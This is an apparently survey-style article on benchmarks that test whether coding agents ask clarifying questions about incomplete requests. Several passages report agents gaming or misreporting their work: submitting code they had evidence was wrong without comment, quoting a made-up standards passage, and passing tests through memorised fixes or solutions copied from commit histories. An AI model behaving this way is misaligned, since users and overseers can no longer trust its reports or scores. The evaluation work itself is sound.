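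In each round of *ClarifyCodeBench*, the agent must either ask exactly one question or submit its code, with a limit of six rounds. Each of the 419 problems has one to three gaps, which the annotators made only by deleting text. If the agent's question matches one of the annotators' questions, it receives the deleted information. Otherwise, it is told that the point is not ambiguous.

The score rewards agents for asking the right questions early. If an agent asks n questions about a problem with K gaps, and hᵢ is 1 when question i hits a new gap and 0 otherwise, then

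TKQR = [sum over i = 1 to n of hᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / [sum over i = 1 to min(n, K) of 1 / log₂(i + 1)]

TKQR stands for turn-discounted key question rate. Suppose a problem has two gaps, and the agent asks an irrelevant question, then asks about one of the gaps, then writes its code. The numerator is 1/log₂3, or 0.63, and the denominator is 1 + 0.63, so the score is 0.39. An agent that asks one good question about a problem with three gaps and then stops gets a perfect 1, because the denominator also has only one term, so it helps to look at the number of questions too. The problems needed 1.65 questions on average.

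| Model | Questions per problem | TKQR | Pass rate, complete problem | Pass rate, incomplete problem with questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 35.0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 52.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 47.5% | 27.7% |

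GPT-5 was the best at programming in the group but asked fewer than half the questions it needed. Turning on Claude Sonnet 4.5's extended reasoning lowered the average number of questions it asked from 0.29 to 0.24. When a problem had two gaps, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time. Models often noticed missing units or rounding rules, but rarely noticed missing rules for breaking ties or ordering updates.

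Not every deletion in *ClarifyCodeBench* created a real gap. One problem describes a stack of 100 cards and up to 100 commands, each of which adds or removes a card. The annotators deleted a sentence stating that the stack is never empty when a card must be removed. The remaining text still implies this, because the stack starts with 100 cards and each command removes at most one. A model nevertheless wrote code that starts with an empty stack and crashes. The code ignored the starting cards, which the problem still stated, so a careful programmer would have had no reason to ask.

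### Results from the second half of 2026

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same problems, plus 80 with no missing details. With the benchmark's standard prompt, 59% of GPT-5.5's questions were about a real gap (precision), but it asked only 15% of the necessary questions (recall). Grok 4.5 was similar, with 42% precision and 16% recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest recall, at 32%.

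GPT-5.5's TKQR was 0.16, compared with 0.21 for GPT-5 in the original test. These scores suggest that detection of missing details has not improved as much as programming ability. They are not good evidence of a decline, because the two runs had different limits on questions and Fang and colleagues used a low reasoning setting.

They also ran one model, Qwen3.8-27B, in two harnesses. In Claude Code, it asked 6% of the necessary questions and asked needless questions on 5% of the complete problems. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, it asked 8% of the necessary questions and asked needless questions on 32.5% of the complete problems. The harness can apparently make an agent ask many more questions without making it much better at finding missing details.

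SWE-Clar tests the most recent models. Agents must question a simulated client before they build anything, and afterwards they take a quiz on what the client wants. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the quiz, Claude Fable 5.1 84.3% and Claude Opus 5 84.0%. Li and colleagues also measured how much the questions helped two weaker models. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects with no client contact, 49% after asking questions and 75% when it received all the requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%.

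Both models evidently failed to discover important requirements. Outright misunderstanding of the client's answers seems to explain little of this, since the nine models tested gave wrong quiz answers on only 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed.

Current agents are therefore fairly good at drawing out requirements when told to ask. SWE-Clar can't show whether they would ask without being told to, because its instructions require them to ask about critical details. Nobody appears to have repeated Ambig-SWE's detection experiment with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so it is unknown how often the newest agents notice gaps unprompted in a large codebase.

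### Three explanations for silence

An agent may say nothing about a missing detail because it didn't notice it. It may also have noticed but judged the omission harmless, perhaps because any reasonable choice would do, or recognised that the detail mattered and carried on anyway. These cases call for different remedies, but a missed-question rate counts them all the same way.

Results under different instructions show that models can recognise at least some missing details. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed 81% of the shortened issues, but only 9% after its instructions were reworded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 85% of the key questions in *ClarEval*, where the prompt forbids guessing, but asked only 0.29 questions per problem in *ClarifyCodeBench*. Qwen 3 Coder never asked when questions were optional, but averaged six per issue, more than any other model, when Vijayvargiya and colleagues forced it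 to ask.

All three models could identify missing information, but this doesn't prove that they had noticed it when they didn't mention it. An instruction to check for missing details may cause an agent to look for them when it would otherwise have just started coding.

Test results are even weaker evidence of whether an agent noticed a missing detail. Fang and colleagues' method for choosing questions raised GPT-5.5's recall from 15% to 37%, but its pass rate on the incomplete problems rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. Skipping a question evidently did not usually cause it to fail. GPT-5.5 may be good at judging which gaps are harmless, but it may also have noticed nothing and chosen defaults that were usually right, or remembered the original problems, which are public.

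The text a model writes while it works is more informative. In Ambig-SWE's issue about two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder wrote that it should check "what the actual issue is referring to" and then chose an interpretation. It had clearly noticed some uncertainty, although in that setting nobody had told it that it could ask.

*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares the record of each run with a list of the information an agent should establish before coding. Agents covered the purpose and scope of a request best. Codex covered only 42% of the points about how the code is organised and 42% of those about what the data means. These figures may understate what agents noticed, because an agent can consider a point without writing it down.

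An agent's closing message also doesn't show whether the agent noticed a decision that the message leaves out. Fang and colleagues had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, make 40 small changes to real Python projects, while a separate review looked for decisions that a developer might want to check. The closing messages and the review together listed 262 decisions, of which 116 were missing from the closing messages. Claude Opus 5 may have weighed some of these and not mentioned them, and it may not have recognized others as choices.

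SWE-Clar copies an agent's context at the end of the questioning phase, then uses one copy for coding and the other for the quiz. Researchers could use a similar technique to test whether a silent agent noticed a gap, by copying its context just before it fills the gap and asking the copy what the request leaves open. If the copy can't name the gap, the original almost certainly hadn't noticed it. A correct answer doesn't show that the original noticed it, though, because the question prompts the copy to look for gaps.

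## Missing details that appear only during the work

Some gaps aren't visible in the request. One database task in HiL-Bench refers to an "overall" rating, and the agent can see that this is ambiguous only when it opens the database and finds seven rating columns with similar names. In one of the software tasks, a server that listens on all network addresses must record each address separately, but the description doesn't say which address families to include. A developer might not notice the gap until writing the code that builds the list.

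Running the code can also reveal a missing detail. Suppose the agent finishes the customer export, tries it and sees 40 customers listed twice, because the company once merged two databases. The agent could keep the older record for each customer, the newer one or both. The user didn't mention duplicates and may not know they exist.

HiL-Bench can capture discoveries like these because agents can ask at any point. Trinh and colleagues also tested how much agents depend on exploring their environment. On the database tasks, an agent asked about 61% of blockers with access to the environment and 11% without it.

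About one blocker in ten was therefore recognisable from the request alone, such as a query for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric. The drop may slightly exaggerate the point, because HiL-Bench answers only specific questions, and an agent that can't see the column names will struggle to ask one.

### How annotators plant the blockers

HiL-Bench's software tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, and its database tasks come from BIRD, a benchmark of SQL queries. The software tasks have an average of 3.55 blockers each, and the database tasks have 3.99. Contradictions make up 31% of blockers in the software tasks, compared with 13% in the database tasks.

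Human annotators created the blockers by editing the task descriptions and also the code, the database contents and the notes that define business terms. They could not leave obvious placeholders such as "TODO". The software projects come without their past versions, where an agent might have found the original wording. Independent auditors then checked each blocker against seven criteria:

- Realism: the gap could plausibly occur in real engineering or data analysis.
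- Criticality: work done without resolving it would be wrong or unusable, and not just in need of polish.
- Objectivity: it has one exact answer, such as "use |via| with no spaces".
- Vast search space: the agent can't find the answer by guessing or by trying every option. A precise timeout in milliseconds qualifies, but "3 retries" doesn't, because experienced developers would guess it.
- Independence: the answer to one blocker doesn't reveal the answer to another.
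- No contamination: the answer appears nowhere in the code, tests, database or documentation.
- Non-contrivance: the gap arises from the existing task and isn't a new requirement that no engineer would think to ask about.

Trinh and colleagues also used trial runs to filter the tasks. They kept a task only if models passed it less than 5% of the time without answers and at least one model passed it at least 85% of the time when given all the answers at the start.

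These checks make a failure on HiL-Bench easier to interpret than one on Ambig-SWE. But the criteria exclude gaps that a good developer fills from habit or by reading the code, such as the time zone in the customer export.

### Scoring the questions

The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human(). Its system prompt mentions a knowledgeable human collaborator and instructs it to use the tool for anything it can't resolve from the environment. The language model Llama 3.3 70B compares each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question is about one of them, the tool returns an answer the annotators wrote in advance. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

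The tool is less helpful than a colleague would be. It treats a question as irrelevant if the question raises the right topic without identifying the specific gap, and it gives at most one answer even if a question covers three blockers. In a comparison with human labels, 97% of the questions the model accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

The score combines two measures:

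precision = questions that target a blocker / all questions asked

recall = blockers the agent asked about / all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions and finds four of them. Its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8% (4/50), so its Ask-F1 is about 14.5%, compared with 44% for an ordinary average. An agent that asks a single question and finds a blocker has 100% precision and 20% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. It scores more than twice as high as the first agent, although it leaves four blockers unresolved and will almost certainly fail the task.

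### Results on the original models

With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass@3 of 69.1% on the software tasks. When it had to decide what to ask, its score fell to 9.4%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. All the models ran in the same open-source harness, SWE-agent. The table shows their results when they could ask questions. The last row is GPT-5.5, a newer model.

| Model | Software: precision, recall, Ask-F1 | Software: pass@3 | Database: precision, recall, Ask-F1 | Database: pass@3 |
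|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26%, 35%, 30% | 9% | 54%, 61%, 57% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48%, 36%, 41% | 5% | 36%, 59%, 44% | 35% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57%, 24%, 33% | 2% | 55%, 14%, 22% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52%, 27%, 36% | 1% | 54%, 23%, 32% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43%, 55%, 48% | 32% | 69%, 52%, 59% | 27% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found far more of the blockers in the database tasks than in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that software tasks resemble code the models have seen many times, so the models apply a familiar pattern and overlook the missing detail. They have no such pattern for a company's own definition of an "overcrowded" school. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit GPT-5.3 Codex or GPT-5.4, whose recall was slightly lower on the database tasks.

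Ask-F1 is a poor predictor of which agent will finish a task. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the software tasks, 36% to 30%, but passed far fewer of them. GPT-5.4 asked only 1.8 questions per task, about half of them relevant, while Claude asked 4.7 and wasted most of them. To pass a task with three or four blockers, an agent needs an answer to each one, so recall matters more than precision. Low precision mainly wastes the user's time.

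### How the agents failed

Trinh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify more than 3,600 failed runs and checked random samples by hand. They describe a characteristic failure for each family of models.

GPT models tended to act on wrong beliefs. On the database tasks, such errors accounted for 76% to 89% of the reasoning failures of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, and the option to ask made little difference. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", even though its instructions stated that the column did not exist in the production database. In another task, about mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind.

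Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short summary of the same research, reports that this happened in 45% of the model's "alignment failures", runs in which the agent pursues the wrong objective or makes something up. But that is only nine of 20 failures, all on database tasks. The model had no tool for asking in those nine runs, though it could still have reported the problem in its final message.

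When the tool was available, models sometimes submitted work despite clear evidence that it was wrong. This happened in 8 of Claude's 20 alignment failures, 12 of GPT-5.3 Codex's 34 and 11 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 35. Only Claude wrote outright that a task was impossible, and only on database tasks. On software tasks, agents submitted failing code without comment. GPT-5.3 Codex would resubmit several times in a row even after a prompt to reconsider.

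Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 questions per database task, and only 36% of them targeted a blocker. It averaged just 2.7 questions per software task, where Claude's questions were the least precise.

Asking still seems to have helped Gemini on the database tasks. Without the tool, it often explored without running the query it needed. These failures fell from 28 to 3 when it had the tool. Wrong-parameter errors also fell, from 19 to 14, though Trinh and colleagues emphasise that these errors rose from 38% to 82% of its tool-use failures.

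They regard these patterns as stable, distinctive effects of how each model family was trained. But GPT-5.5 is already an exception, since it found 55% of the software blockers, more than any other model in the table. The patterns are more useful as a list of possible failures than as a description of each model family.

### Is judgment the bottleneck?

Trinh and colleagues conclude that agents are limited by their judgment about when to ask, not by their coding ability. The drop from 69.1% to 9.4% is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never pass without answers. An agent that doesn't ask will therefore fail nearly all of them. Other ways of choosing tasks produce much smaller drops. On the SWE-Bench Pro variants in LHAW, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a pass@3 of 79% without being able to ask questions.

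Recall is better evidence, since nothing in the selection stopped an agent from asking. The four older models in the table asked about only 24% to 36% of the software blockers, even though they had been told that a person was available to help. Models with higher recall also tended to succeed more often. Of the ten models with published database results, the four that found at least 55% of the blockers had a pass@3 of 33% to 39%, while the four that found 23% or fewer had a pass@3 of 5% to 17%. Stronger models may simply be better at both asking and coding, but the full-information scores show that they had the coding ability to score much higher.

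It is harder to say whether the models lack judgment, because instructions and the harness also have large effects. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several commercial and open-source harnesses. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in Codex had a pass@3 of 7%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had 3%. In SWE-agent, the same models had scored 29% and 27% across the whole benchmark. Some of the harnesses strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code, which may partly explain why agents didn't ask.

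Trinh and colleagues then gave the agents an extra tool for asking and stronger instructions, including that the agent "MUST ask" and would fail if it didn't. Codex went from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per attempt, and its pass@3 rose to 53%. GPT-5.5 evidently could identify many of the blockers but had not been looking for them. Claude Code improved much less, to 15% at best. A rule against inferring answers from the code ("even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough") had more effect on it.

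That rule suits HiL-Bench, where the answers are never in the code. In ordinary work, it would make an agent ask which time zone to use even when the invoice export already settles it. HiL-Bench would not penalise this habit much. Its precision metric detects irrelevant questions, but the benchmark, like *ClarEval*, has no fully specified tasks, so a high score can come from either good judgment or a general readiness to ask.

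The same limitation applies to stopping. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of agents whose repairs run into faults in the environment, counts two opposite errors: continuing after the agent has enough evidence that it is blocked, and handing the problem to a person when a repair was still possible. HiL-Bench can detect the first error but provides little information about the second.

The results support a narrower claim than the one about judgment. In early 2026, agents working on software tasks didn't ask about most of the missing details they couldn't guess, and this hurt their results far more than their coding errors did. Elfeki and colleagues call this a training problem, and they improved a smaller model's questions and pass rate by rewarding relevant questions during training.

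### Scores at the end of 2026

Newer models score much higher. On December 5, 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led the HiL-Bench leaderboard with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The margins of error are more than four points, so these three are effectively tied. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0%, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.4. These figures appear to be pass@3 for software and database tasks combined.

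The leaderboard isn't strictly comparable with the original results. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on it, compared with the 24% that Trinh and colleagues first reported, while the scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex hardly changed. Even starting from 38.3%, the best score has doubled. It is now within the 75% to 89% range that Elfeki and colleagues give for the original models with full information, so little of the gap may remain on these tasks.

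The strict selection of tasks makes the scores more informative here. If agents can't guess the answers, one that passes 80% of the tasks must have either asked for most of the answers or seen the tasks before. The second is possible because 200 of the 300 tasks are public.

Newer models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, below both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, below GPT-5.5. These differences are close to the margins of error, but they don't suggest that asking improves automatically with each release. Developers may have started training models to ask. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a model that works through obstacles and "asks for clarification when needed", but does not attribute this to a particular training method.

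Agents that score well on HiL-Bench may still be unable to gather requirements across a whole organisation, because one tool holds every answer and the agent never has to work out whom to ask. SWE-CoWork is harder in this respect, since 26 simulated colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra fully completed fewer than 8% of SWE-CoWork's assignments.

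### Answers that arrive partway through

An agent that discovers a gap halfway through a task may already have built on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much the missing detail still helps at different points in a task. In 84 of LHAW's variants, they stopped the agent from asking questions and inserted a message with the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the agent needed for the complete task.

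The table gives pass@3 on MCP-Atlas, where timing mattered most.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

A goal supplied 10% of the way through the work is worth almost as much as one in the original request, but most of its value is gone by 30%. This makes sense because nearly everything an agent does depends on its goal. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input details, such as which file to use, keep their value until about halfway. But the advantage at 30% and 50% is only three points, and each row covers at most 28 combinations of task and model, so it could be noise.

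They also write that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Their software results contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, an agent that never learned a missing constraint had a pass@3 of 56%. Learning it 10% of the way through raised this to 81%, the same as having it from the start, and learning it 90% of the way through still gave 68%. Late answers may be more useful in coding because an agent can often add a rule to a function it has already written. But only 18 of the variants were software repairs.

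An agent may not be able to ask at the 10% point about gaps that appear only during the work. It can still read the relevant code and data before it starts writing, to find more of the gaps while they are easy to fix. Trinh and colleagues found that in SWE-agent, Claude models explored more before asking, while GPT models asked early. When GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, however, it also explored first.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask questions freely in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany's tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at the halfway point on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If clarifying a goal loses its value as quickly in office work as on MCP-Atlas, many of those questions came too late to help.

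## What agents do in place of asking, and what it costs

An agent that doesn't ask about a missing detail still has to write code that settles it. It may look for evidence in the project by searching the repository or running the program to see what goes wrong. It may also rely on what the model learned in training or pick a common default, but what is usual in other projects may not be what this user wants.

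### How agents fill a gap

In Ambig-SWE's Hidden setting, the agent gets a shortened issue and can't ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 made up for the missing details by exploring the codebase at length and trying several fixes. This cost so much that Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran the model on only 100 of the 500 issues in that setting.

Searching works when the repository contains evidence of what the user wants. The summary of the byte-input issue doesn't name the faulty method, but it mentions a counterpart that handles both text and binary data, so an agent can look for pairs of similar methods and compare them. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it gave its investigating agents access to each task's repository, because nearby code and project conventions can often clarify a description that looks ambiguous.

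An agent can also reproduce the error, a step the Ambig-SWE prompts included. For the byte-input issue, the agent could call each candidate method with bytes until one crashed, and the error message would give the method and the line. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that better programming models recover more of the missing information this way. But a crash shows only what the program does now, so the agent still has to decide what the program should do instead. A new feature, such as the customer export, has no error to reproduce.

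Qwen 3 Coder relied more on memory. On the issue about two-digit years, it quoted a supposed passage from RFC 2616, the 1999 standard for web traffic. The passage can't be genuine, because it contains the term "IMF-fixdate", which first appeared in a 2014 revision. The model recalled the details incorrectly, but its fix still passed.

An agent can use a default without any evidence about the project. An agent writing the customer export might use UTC and include every customer because most exports do. This is often fine, and the requester may have left the detail out because the usual choice was acceptable. The default is wrong when the company has its own rule, and nothing in the agent's output will look unusual.

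### When the agent remembers the fix

Memorization is a problem in tests that use public code, because the model may have seen the fix during training. If it has, a shortened description is not really incomplete for that model.

In February 2026, OpenAI gave this and faulty tests as its two reasons for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One involves Django, a Python web framework, and its hidden tests require a new parameter called "edit_only" that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2" (it was added in 4.1) and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

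OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised answers. GPT-5 had the fix for each task and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it, while a judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked too much. All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

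These are the most striking examples, and OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks each model had memorised. It found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, because they had the extra information needed to pass the underspecified tests.

Ambig-SWE uses the same 500 issues. An agent that has memorized the fix for an issue can pass in the Hidden setting without the removed details. This makes those details look unimportant and leaves less room for questions to improve the agent's score. The agent also has less reason to ask. How much this affected the results is unknown.

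Knowing Django's release notes makes an agent more useful, just as it does a developer, so not all recall is a flaw in the test. But a model has no such memory of a company's private code, and agents probably handle missing details less well there than their Hidden scores suggest.

SWE-Bench Pro seems less affected by memorisation. OpenAI found rarer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. However, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

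Unintended gaps in the benchmark make this worse. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests require exact class names. The post argues that to solve such tasks, a model needs to read the maintainers' minds or "to have memorized them".

Weak tests can also hide a missing detail, because an agent can leave a requirement out of its code and still pass. In OpenAI's audit, human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks was tests that check too little of the requested feature.

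### What Ambig-SWE's agents gained by asking

All six models in Ambig-SWE solved more of the shortened issues when they had to question the simulated user, and more still when they had the full text. Both differences were statistically significant for every model. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that asking improved performance by up to 74% in relative terms. For example, a rise from 20% to 34.8% of issues solved would be a 74% improvement. Because questions were compulsory, an agent that decides for itself whether to ask would probably gain less.

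With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on the full issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%.

The table below shows how each model did when it had to ask, split by whether the simulated user told it which files to change. The last column is a weighted average of the two groups. For Claude Sonnet 4, it is 0.1224 × 67.24% + 0.8776 × 60.82%, or about 62%.

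| Model | Questions per interaction | Issues where it learned the file locations | Solved without locations | Solved with locations | Solved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0 | 12% | 61% | 67% | 62% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.0 | 19% | 55% | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.8 | 9% | 38% | 60% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.5 | 25% | 25% | 37% | 28% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 4.6 | 31% | 5% | 13% | 7% |
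| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.6 | 30% | 4% | 6% | 5% |

The overall rates for the top two models are uncertain because Vijayvargiya and colleagues give different figures elsewhere in the paper, 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 46% for Qwen 3 Coder. For Sonnet 4, the higher figure of 62% looks more likely. If 41.8% were 89% of its score on the full issues, that score would be 47%, slightly below the roughly 50% that the same calculation gives for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Yet they describe substantial gains from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4. With 62%, Sonnet 4's score on the full issues would be about 69%.

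Asking more questions didn't reliably lead to more solved issues. Llama 3.1 asked the fewest questions, and they were often stock ones, so it learned the least. Deepseek-v2 asked more than any Claude model, and the answers it got added at least as much new information, measured by comparing the meaning of the text before and after the exchange. It still solved only 7% of the issues, since good answers are of little use to a model that can't write the fix.

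Knowing which files to change was associated with large gains for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 and a smaller one for Claude Sonnet 4, which was better at finding the files itself. Qwen 3 Coder's rate fell by three points. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found in its runs that it would get the file paths from the user, then search the codebase for the same files. This wasted a question but may not explain the drop, since Qwen got the locations on only about 93 issues and a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

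When Deepseek-v2 asked questions but didn't learn the file locations, it did worse than in the Hidden setting, where it asked nothing. It had only 30 turns per issue, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the worse result to the turns it wasted looking for the error. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder had up to 100 turns, and getting answers didn't shorten their work. Sonnet's average rose from 65 steps to 75, and Qwen's stayed at about 65.

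These are old models. *Ask or Assume* describes a system using Claude Sonnet 4.5 that separates looking for missing details from coding. It solved 69.4% of the issues in a similar underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified.

### Building software for a client

SWE-Clar tests much newer models, and its tasks come from private freelance jobs, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the solutions. Li and colleagues began with 122 Upwork jobs that had at least eight milestones and 20 messages. They kept the 100 that an agent could complete on a local machine and that automatic tests could grade. GPT-6 Astra extracted the clients' requirements from the original conversations, and two reviewers with industry experience checked the results.

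The agent receives the client's incomplete request and a starter project that meets none of the tested requirements. It can inspect the files and ask a simulated client unlimited questions. A second model checks every reply against the full requirements before the agent sees it, a safeguard that is absent with a real client. The second model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies; 46% of those went from wrong to right, and 3% went from right to wrong.

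The agent decides when it has asked enough, and contact with the client ends before the coding and the quiz begin. A project counts as complete only if it passes every acceptance test.

| Model | Projects completed | Requirements met | Quiz score | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 89% | 88% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 87% | 84% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 87% | 84% | $11.03 |
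| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 84% | 78% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 86% | 81% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 82% | 77% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 82% | 77% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 83% | 72% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 78% | 73% | $0.10 |

With 100 projects, each completion rate has a margin of error of about nine or ten points, so GPT-6 Astra's lead over the Claude models could be luck. The first two columns differ because a project counts as complete only if it meets every requirement, and projects have about five requirements on average.

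A client would still care about the first column. Software that meets four of five requirements may be unusable or may need ten minutes of repair, and the tests can't distinguish these cases.

### Why answers don't close the gap

Asking questions raised GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate from 6% to 49%, compared with 75% when it had all the requirements from the start. Asking therefore recovered 62% of the loss caused by missing requirements, calculated as (49 − 6) / (75 − 6). For GLM-5.3 Flash, it recovered 52%.

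Luna failed a quarter of the projects even with complete requirements, so asking questions would not have prevented those failures. The remaining shortfall of 26 points must have arisen because Luna didn't ask about a requirement, misinterpreted the answer, or lost track of it before writing the code.

Not asking seems to be the largest part of the problem. By the end of the questioning, the simulated client had fully stated only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents chose when to stop, so they could have asked more. But the client was deliberately strict and answered only what the agent asked, while a real client might have volunteered more.

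Those disclosure rates look too low for agents that met 78% to 89% of the requirements. This is partly because the initial request and the starter project already contained some requirements, and because a requirement counted as stated only if the client had covered every important part of it. But the agents must also have filled many gaps correctly from partial answers, the supplied files or common practice. Silent assumptions are often right, which is one reason they are hard to detect when an agent succeeds.

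Misunderstanding accounts for less, since few quiz answers were wrong once the client had fully stated a requirement. Another 2.4% to 14.9% of answers were incomplete, with Luna's share the highest.

For 6% to 8% of all requirements, the quiz answer was right but the code was wrong. In one project, Luna correctly answered that the program should raise an error for malformed historical data and return an empty result for a valid but empty history. But Luna's code converted any input into a list before checking it, so an empty dictionary, which was invalid, became a valid empty list and the program raised no error. Luna had the answer from the client but seems to have followed a routine coding habit instead.

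Across the nine models, the code passed its tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements the agent had explained correctly, compared with 34% to 68% of those it had explained incorrectly. Understanding a requirement probably helps an agent build it, but some of the difference may arise because complicated requirements are harder both to explain and to program.

### Asking first or asking along the way

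Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash did much worse when they could keep asking questions while coding. Luna's completion rate fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Their quiz scores also fell, by 13 and 22 points.

This is surprising because an agent that can ask at any time should be able to resolve gaps that appear only once work has begun. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused the client's latest answers with their own earlier assumptions, some of which were already in the code. The agents may also have put off important questions because they could always ask later. Both explanations fit the lower quiz scores.

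The result agrees with Gulati and colleagues' finding that information about a goal loses most of its value early in a task. It doesn't show that questions during coding are harmful in general, because both models were among the three weakest in the comparison and the alternative to asking during the work was an unlimited round of questions beforehand. An agent that skips that round still needs a way to ask when it finds two conflicting records for the same customer.

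### Tracing failures to requirements, plans or code

SWE-Clar and Ambig-SWE measure how much missing information hurts performance by supplying or withholding it. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same problem in original, unshortened requests. This is the benchmark on which Codex covered only 42% of the points about how code is organised. Its 163 tasks come from 31 Python and Java projects, and the agents can't ask questions.

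The researchers listed requirements that each task's request leaves unstated, 4.5 per task on average. To decide what to list, they interviewed ten software engineers about the information needed before coding. A language model then drafted the lists from the repository, the developers' discussion and the finished fix, and two of the researchers reviewed every entry.

One request describes a bug in the data-cleaning program OpenRefine, in which importing a tab-separated file removes spaces at the edges of cells even when the user has turned trimming off. The unstated requirement is that the fix must not change how the program imports comma-separated files. Reproducing the bug wouldn't reveal this requirement, because the bug occurs only with tab-separated files. A careful programmer would probably respect it anyway, since the request mentions only tab-separated files.

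Zhou and colleagues ran six models in three harnesses, twice per task. The models solved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best combination, Kimi K3 in OpenCode, solved 49.7%. For each failed run, GPT-5.6 Sol compared the run's record with the list of requirements and a reference plan, then attributed the failure to the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong.

| Where the run first went wrong | Share of runs, lowest to highest across the 18 combinations |
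|---|---|
| Requirements | 24.5% to 46.0% |
| Planning | 5.5% to 17.8% |
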